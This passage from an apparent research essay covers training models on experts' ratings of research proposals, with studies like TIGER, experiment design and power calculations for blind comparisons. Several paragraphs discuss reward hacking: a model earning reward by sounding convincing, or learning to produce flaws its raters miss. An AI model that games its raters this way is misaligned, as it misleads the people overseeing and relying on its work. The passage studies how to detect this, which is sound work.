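The critique greatly weakens the question-answering results as evidence about ordinary training, where a developer would try to supply the relevant text. But rating a research proposal can resemble the flawed version. An expert with six minutes cannot run the experiment or search the literature, so the reward doesn't reflect some of what determines whether the proposal is good. Pilot results, or a reliable summary of earlier work, would let raters judge the proposal on more than how convincing it sounds.

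### Models trained on researchers' own ratings

The most relevant work with human raters is *TIGER*, published in November 2026. It built a reward model for each of its two raters, both PhD researchers, and used each reward model to train a small model to write research ideas. Before scoring, another model rewrote every idea in neutral language to keep the small model from earning reward by sounding impressive. A separate AI judge subtracted points for faults such as invented findings, repackaged earlier work and impractical plans.

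Each researcher then compared 30 of the trained model's ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much older model than today's best, without knowing which model had produced which idea. One researcher preferred the trained model's idea in 19 of the 30 pairs and the other in 17, and both results could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not compare the trained model with the same model before training, so the experiment cannot show how much their ratings contributed.

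The AI judge may have contributed more than the taste scores. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language-model raters, compared the full model trained for it with versions trained without one component. It preferred the full model in 69 of 76 pairs against the version trained without the AI judge, and in 51 of 76 against the version trained without Terra's own taste scores.

The two researchers had fairly similar tastes. A reward model trained on the second researcher's ratings predicted 74.7% of the first researcher's preferences, compared with 76.6% for one trained on the first researcher's own ratings. This is more agreement than most studies of research ideas have found, perhaps because the ideas came from five models of very different strength.

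Other projects have replaced expert ratings with cheaper rewards. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used language models to extract rubrics from documents that experts had already written, and used human judges only at the end. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleResearcher, which is trained to write papers using scores from a model that imitates human reviewers, so it can learn those reviewers' mistakes.

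*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a model's prediction of how much a proposed experiment would improve results. According to the paper, a proposal with a high predicted gain may still be invalid or repeat an earlier one. A team can check such predictions by running some of the experiments, but the method suits only research whose success can be measured by a number.

### Testing the method with experts who disagree

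A team could do a trial run by replacing Ye and Benton's single expert with several language models. It would give the models different instructions and adjust those instructions until the models agreed on about 53% of pairs, as often as the researchers in TASTE did. If fine-tuning on written feedback no longer worked, the team would learn this without using any researchers' time.

An experiment with human raters could not report the performance gap recovered, because finding the maximum would take 100,000 human ratings. It would have to rely on blind comparisons between models, which are weak evidence when experts disagree. If two experts agree on 53% of pairs, and all pairs are equally hard, each expert matches the majority view of the field about 62% of the time. If training then improved a model enough that the field would prefer its new proposal to its old one in 70% of pairs, individual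 experts would choose the new proposal only 55% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 55% from an even split takes about 800 comparisons, whereas 47 would be enough with a judge who always matched the majority view.

An even result from a small study is hard to interpret. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, the trained model's proposals won 25 comparisons with proposals derived from published papers, lost 25 and tied 10. The two kinds of proposal may have been equally good, or the graduate students who judged them may have been unable to tell which were better.

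The team would also need baselines other than the untrained model. Ye and Benton's weak grader recovered 39% of the gap without learning anything from the expert, so a second copy of the model should train on an uncorrected grader. A third copy could train on the same expert ratings shuffled among the proposals, which would show how much of any improvement comes from the training procedure itself. Each version needs several runs because over-optimisation begins at different points in different runs.

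One panel of experts should supply the training ratings, and both that panel and a second one should judge the results. If only the first panel prefers the trained model, the model has probably learned that panel's tastes. *TIGER* made a similar comparison using its language-model raters. Each rater favored the model trained on its own scores over the models trained on other raters' scores, which won between 3% and 37% of the time. The two PhD researchers did not take part in that test.

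Human raters' standards may drift over a long experiment, so at each check for over-optimisation the team should mix proposals from the current model with proposals from an earlier checkpoint, without telling raters which is which. If scores on a five-point scale typically vary by 0.9 points, 100 ratings of each kind would usually be enough to detect a fall of 0.4 points. Detecting a fall of 0.2 points would take about 320 of each.

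Finally, the team should measure how often its experts approve flawed work, as Wen and colleagues did. Alignment proposals have no answer key, but a few experts could spend days checking a random sample from before and after training, reading the literature and running pilot experiments. The team could then calculate what share of the seriously flawed proposals the ordinary raters had scored highly. If that share rose during training, the model would be learning to produce flaws that its raters miss, even if its average rating was still going up.
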